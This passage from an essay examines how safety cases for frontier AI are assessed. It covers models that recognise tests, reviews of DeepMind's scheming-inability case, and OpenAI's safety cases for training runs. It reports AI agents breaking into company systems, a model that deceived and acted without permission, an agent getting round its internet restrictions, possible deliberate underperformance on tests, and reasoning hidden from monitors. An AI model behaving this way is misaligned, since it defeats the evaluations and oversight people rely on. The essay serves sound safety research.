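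Porter and colleagues use the example of an imaginary driverless taxi service in a city. If the taxis prevented ten deaths among passengers and caused two among pedestrians, a calculation that adds up lives would favour the service. Porter and colleagues would first ask what the pedestrians gain, because they think that no group should bear only risk, and that a group with very small benefits should receive more or be compensated. Taxi drivers who lose their jobs would also have a claim. If the developer could not remove such a problem, they would regard the service as unacceptable, however large the total benefit.

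The affected groups, or representatives they trust, then join a team of specialists to look for a distribution that everyone can endorse. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present in case the most powerful parties try to dominate. This gives the people who bear the risk a say in the threshold. In aviation, by contrast, the people who wrote DO-178C were mostly engineers from manufacturers and regulators, and passengers had little part in it.

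Porter and colleagues' method leaves people to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable and how to measure harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy. People could also disagree about when an objection is "reasonable". A pedestrian might reject any extra risk from a taxi she will never use, while the operator might think that cleaner air is enough compensation. Somebody also has to decide whose objections count. Porter and colleagues ask whether to include the miners who dig up the raw materials, or future generations who will live with the environmental effects.

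*Ethics in conversation*, by Kaas, Porter and colleagues, applies the template to a voice agent for healthcare. According to the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, the agent was Dora, Ufonia's tool for clinical conversations. A complication missed by such a tool would harm the patient, while an unnecessary referral would mostly take up the clinic's time. A clinic that considered only the effects on itself when setting the threshold for a referral would refer too few patients.

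## How AI safety cases have been assessed

A company that develops advanced AI has a conflict of interest much like the clinic's. It decides how much evidence of safety is enough and profits from a release, while other people would bear much of any harm. Some companies have begun to write safety cases for *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The British government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

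### Why the evidence is harder to judge

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to argue that a model is safe. An *inability* argument is that the model cannot cause a given harm, a *control* argument is that it could but safeguards would stop it, and a *trustworthiness* argument is that it could but developers can trust it not to. In 2025 they thought inability arguments might be enough for existing models, and expected developers to need the others later. For cyberattacks, developers needed them by July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, nobody could plausibly argue that the strongest models were unable to attack a computer network.

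Incidents like this are the start of a failure history, but assessors cannot yet calculate much from it. A shutdown system stays the same for years and engineers can count the demands on it, but a developer may replace a frontier model within months, and the new model may behave differently in the same setting. The incidents also do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar opportunities earlier agents had.

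Assessors also lack an agreed standard. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has nothing comparable to DO-178C, the guideline for airliner software, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests in which researchers give a model a task and watch what it does. The results bear on safety only if the model would behave the same way in use. The simulated demands on the shutdown system raised a similar doubt, but that system could not recognise a simulator and behave better in response, whereas language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

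Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. But the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without a lot more work. This is what Goodenough and colleagues call an undercutting defeater, because the results may be accurate and still not support the claim.

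Bayes' rule shows how much damage the defeater does. Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.95. A dangerous model passes with probability 0.10 if it does not recognise the test, and 0.95 if it does. An assessor starts out 80 per cent confident that the model is safe, and it passes. (All the figures are invented.)

| Chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence afterwards |
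|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 97% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 93% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 88% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 81% |

More tests may not help. If a model recognises either every test or none, and the chance that it recognises them is 50 per cent, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, however many tests the model passes.

A failed test is still informative. With the same 50 per cent chance that the model recognises the test, a dangerous model fails 47.5 per cent of the time and a safe one 5 per cent, so a failure is 9.5 times as probable if the model is dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. A decision to release the model would have depended on whether it could recognise tests, but the decision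 not to release it did not.

To investigate this defeater, assessors need to do more than count how often a model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and training could remove the remarks without removing the recognition. Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals that accompany suspicion of a test in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is better evidence than a count of mentions because it bears on whether the suspicion affects behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further work, though somebody would still have to choose those thresholds.

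### Seven parts at 99.3 per cent

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. They filled in part of it with invented details. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on watching for new kinds after release. One claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

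- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day;
- the developer revises the safety case within another five days;
- staff take the model offline within one day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds.

Each subclaim rests on evidence and on a side claim about that evidence, for instance that a shutdown drill was realistic. A further side claim is that the three stages follow one another without delay. This makes seven parts, and the argument needs them all. If an assessor has the same confidence p in each part and the errors are independent, then for 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion

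p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

The sum-of-doubts rule gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of about 0.7 per cent add up to 5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues thought that 99.3 per cent confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims. A case with 100 such claims would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either rule for general use, but the arithmetic still holds when a conclusion needs every part and the errors are independent. Barrett and colleagues themselves doubt that the errors here are independent, because the same team and budget may support all three stages. If the parts were always either all true or all false, 95 per cent in each would be enough.

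The claim could also be true when one of its parts is false. If detection takes two days and revision three, the model is still offline within seven. Developers can also reach high confidence in one part by combining sources. Barrett and colleagues mention detecting attacks by analysing criminals' online chat groups and by sharing reports between companies' security teams. If confidence in each method were 92 per cent and the errors were independent, confidence that at least one works would be 1 − 0.08², or about 99.4 per cent. The figure of 99.3 per cent is therefore a fair warning about long chains of necessary claims, but not all AI safety cases need to take that form.

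Some doubts about this argument would remain under any rule for combining numbers. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some have exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed. Staff who follow the shutdown procedure in a drill might not follow it when it would cost the company a lot of money. The reasoning is also circular, because the developer monitors for new attacks that it cannot foresee, but to accept a remaining doubt about the monitoring, it has to assess the harm from the attacks that the monitoring would miss. Barrett and colleagues suggest more emphasis on making society resilient to such attacks.

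### A panel of fifty copies

Human experts could estimate how confident to be in each part of a safety case, but their judgements vary and are hard to reproduce. Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi panel made up entirely of copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They ran 50 copies and assigned each a role from a list of 40, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

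They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's training data ended in October 2023 and the questions appeared after 1 December 2023, so it should not have seen the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, although some of them had at least six months' more information. This is encouraging, but calibration is only one part of accuracy. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a panel that gave every event a 35 per cent probability would be perfectly calibrated but would not help predict which ones would happen. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus.

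Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them a probability of between 62 and 73 per cent, including 67 per cent for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. When they ran the procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. They saw this consistency as an advantage over human panels, but consistent estimates from the same model can still be wrong.

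Agreement within the panel is weak evidence for the same reason. Copies of one model had the same training, so they probably share most of their mistakes. Telling one to answer as an economist does not give it an economist's experience. If each copy's estimate is typically wrong by 20 percentage points and the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.8, the average of all 50 estimates is still typically wrong by about 18 points.

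Their weighting does not solve this problem, because it favours copies whose estimates changed least between rounds. Cooke's method instead gives more weight to experts who have been right. Disagreement may be more useful than agreement, since the panel was somewhat more likely to be wrong on questions where its members differed more. With 100 questions, however, this result narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent significance level.

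AI forecasting has improved a great deal since GPT-4o-mini. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. The best model had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and a simple extrapolation suggested that models would catch up around the end of 2026. A new panel would therefore probably do much better on the Metaculus questions. However, skill at forecasting public events may not carry over to questions about a developer's internal procedures, for which there is much less public data. Fifty copies of even a very good model would also still share its errors.

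### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

The fullest public review of an AI safety case concerns one that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Their argument had two main steps:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
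- Tests indicate that the model lacks one or the other.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examined this argument. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

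They concentrated on the premise about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers looked for cases in which people caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without any stealth, and chose two:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more.
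- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Whether these are counterexamples depends on what counts as severe. DeepMind's case did not define the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's failure meets this threshold, but Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and had left society to decide exactly where that begins. Both incidents might fall short of that standard, so the apparent dispute about evidence is partly about values.

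Both failures were also accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. But they show that a single change to the right system can do enormous damage if ordinary checks let it through. A saboteur who knew this would need to hide only one change, perhaps by making it look like a mistake. The failures make it doubtful that a scheming model would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans have, though they do not show that it would need none.

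The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included the software and tools around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They noted that planning and understanding what other people think make a model more useful as well as stealthier. The developer is therefore working to improve some abilities that its safety case relies on the model lacking, so it needs to state what would cause the case to expire.

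Some of their objections are less persuasive, such as their criticism of the argument for using "or", which doesn't fit the format they prefer. If severe harm really requires two abilities, showing that a model lacks either one is enough to rule that harm out. The more serious problem is that both sets of tests could mislead for the same reason, since a model that deliberately did badly on one set would probably have done so on the other.

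The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had published it as research. Bloomfield also co-invented Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so the review is not independent evidence that the method works.

### What the formal weighing added

Two of the reviewers used confirmation theory, the idea behind the likelihood ratio, to weigh the test results. They considered whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use.

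They concluded that the results gave *moderate* confirmation to the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only *weak* confirmation to the claim that it was not stealthy enough to be dangerous in use. They gave the same two ratings for situational awareness. In both cases, the support weakened in the inference from test results to behaviour in use, which would also be less reliable if the model could recognise tests.

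The two reviewers did not publish likelihood ratios in their main report because the numbers would have been very subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreements were about what the tests measured. They found that estimating the ratios made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend the exercise to other reviewers only if time permits.

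This result partly supports both sides of the dispute about formal methods. The reviewers used the formula to find good questions, then answered them using their own judgement. However, this is only two people's impression, and nobody compared their work with that of reviewers who had not used confirmation theory.

The review also allows a rough comparison between first impressions and structured analysis. Before the structured work began, each member of the team read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. These lists together contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had noticed more of them. The structured analysis left out some early doubts, including that a model might be partly able to scheme, whereas the argument treats it as either able or unable, and that a model needs no stealth if nobody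 is monitoring it effectively.

Experienced readers seem to have found many of the faults quickly, as defenders of tacit judgement would expect. But they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may have guided even their first reading. The later work also turned vague doubts into evidence-backed objections that DeepMind could answer.

### Safety case or risk report

Feakins and colleagues work on safety assurance at the University of York, where GSN originated. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, assess the risks and change the design to reduce them. AI researchers have mostly written cases about finished models. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where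 aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

Some critics worry that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", the kind of paperwork Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. They also argue that the usual reason for adopting safety cases, their success in other industries, doesn't support a method that leaves out what those industries do.

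Their proposal would help most where test results are hard to trust. If a developer removes information about biological weapons from the training data, for instance, there is some reason, independent of test results, to expect the model to know little about them. But AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker spar affects the strength of a wing. Evidence about development is therefore likely to be weaker for AI than for aircraft, and developers will still need tests.

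According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has the more basic objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. A risk report, which estimates how dangerous a model is, fits Greenblatt's view better because its writers can conclude that the danger is high without failing at their task.

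Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also collects evidence about risk throughout development. A safety case and a risk report could contain the same evidence, and a company under commercial pressure can slant either one. They differ mostly in what their writers set out to do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, which would correct for some of that difference.

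Anthropic has published risk reports about sabotage by its models, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed one from the summer of 2025 and another on Claude Opus 4.6. Both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Their agreement carries some weight, but "very low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, just as Sherman Kent's colleagues meant very different odds by "serious possibility".

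### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

AI can now write much of a safety case, so a good document no longer shows that anybody understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever decides whether to deploy a model should have to demonstrate sufficient understanding.

In their method, the decision-maker makes a small assurance case about herself, with the main claim that she understands enough to make the decision. It covers the decision, how she has framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she does not understand and says whether it matters.

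In one imaginary example, a robotics company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. An examiner might ask the manager in charge what would happen if the agent wrote code faster than her engineers could review it. If she answered that the engineers would approve more of it without reading it properly, she would be showing knowledge she might never have thought to write down. The method can therefore reveal some tacit knowledge, because people use that knowledge to answer the examiner's questions.

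Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Even a manager who did well on them could understand DeepMind's argument perfectly without knowing that its premise about stealth is doubtful. Somebody also has to decide how much understanding is enough, and that may be the company that wants to deploy the model.

### Safety cases for training runs

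Most AI safety cases so far have covered releasing or using a model, but a model can also cause harm during training. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. That month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

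The guidelines cover safeguards, management and the investigation of incidents. Developers should keep agents in isolated environments, attack those environments to find weaknesses, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could stop the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to a model's later use.

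The guidelines are sensible precautions, but they are a list of things to do, so they resemble DO-178C more than a safety case. thezvi welcomes them as a large improvement but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The blog also suggests counting an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Assessors lack failure history, and this would give them more of it, since blocked attempts are presumably more common than successful ones.

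By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Safety arguments based on these measures are control arguments, which require the monitoring to work but do not require anyone to show that the model is harmless. OpenAI therefore tests how easily a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

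Another proposal, from OpenAI, would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not specify how to enforce this requirement or what role governments would play. OpenAI would set the levels partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the level at which its developer must present a safety case.

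### Assessors inside the company

Several managers who can each stop a training run are better than one, but they all work for the same company. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from within. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, these organisations will see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models and training data.

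Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is a better mixture of evidence than tests alone. A model that recognises tests could defeat the second claim but would not as easily affect the first, which depends on how OpenAI trained the model. The fourth acts as a side claim for the third, because finding no attempts in the company's records is weak evidence if nobody could have detected them. The claims are still not independent, because a model that had learned to hide its reasoning could pass the tests and leave nothing suspicious in the records.

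According to thezvi, the assessors will not have the same access as employees, which falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how the removals affect what readers can assess. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A regulator would then know that evidence is missing, but not how much difference it would make.
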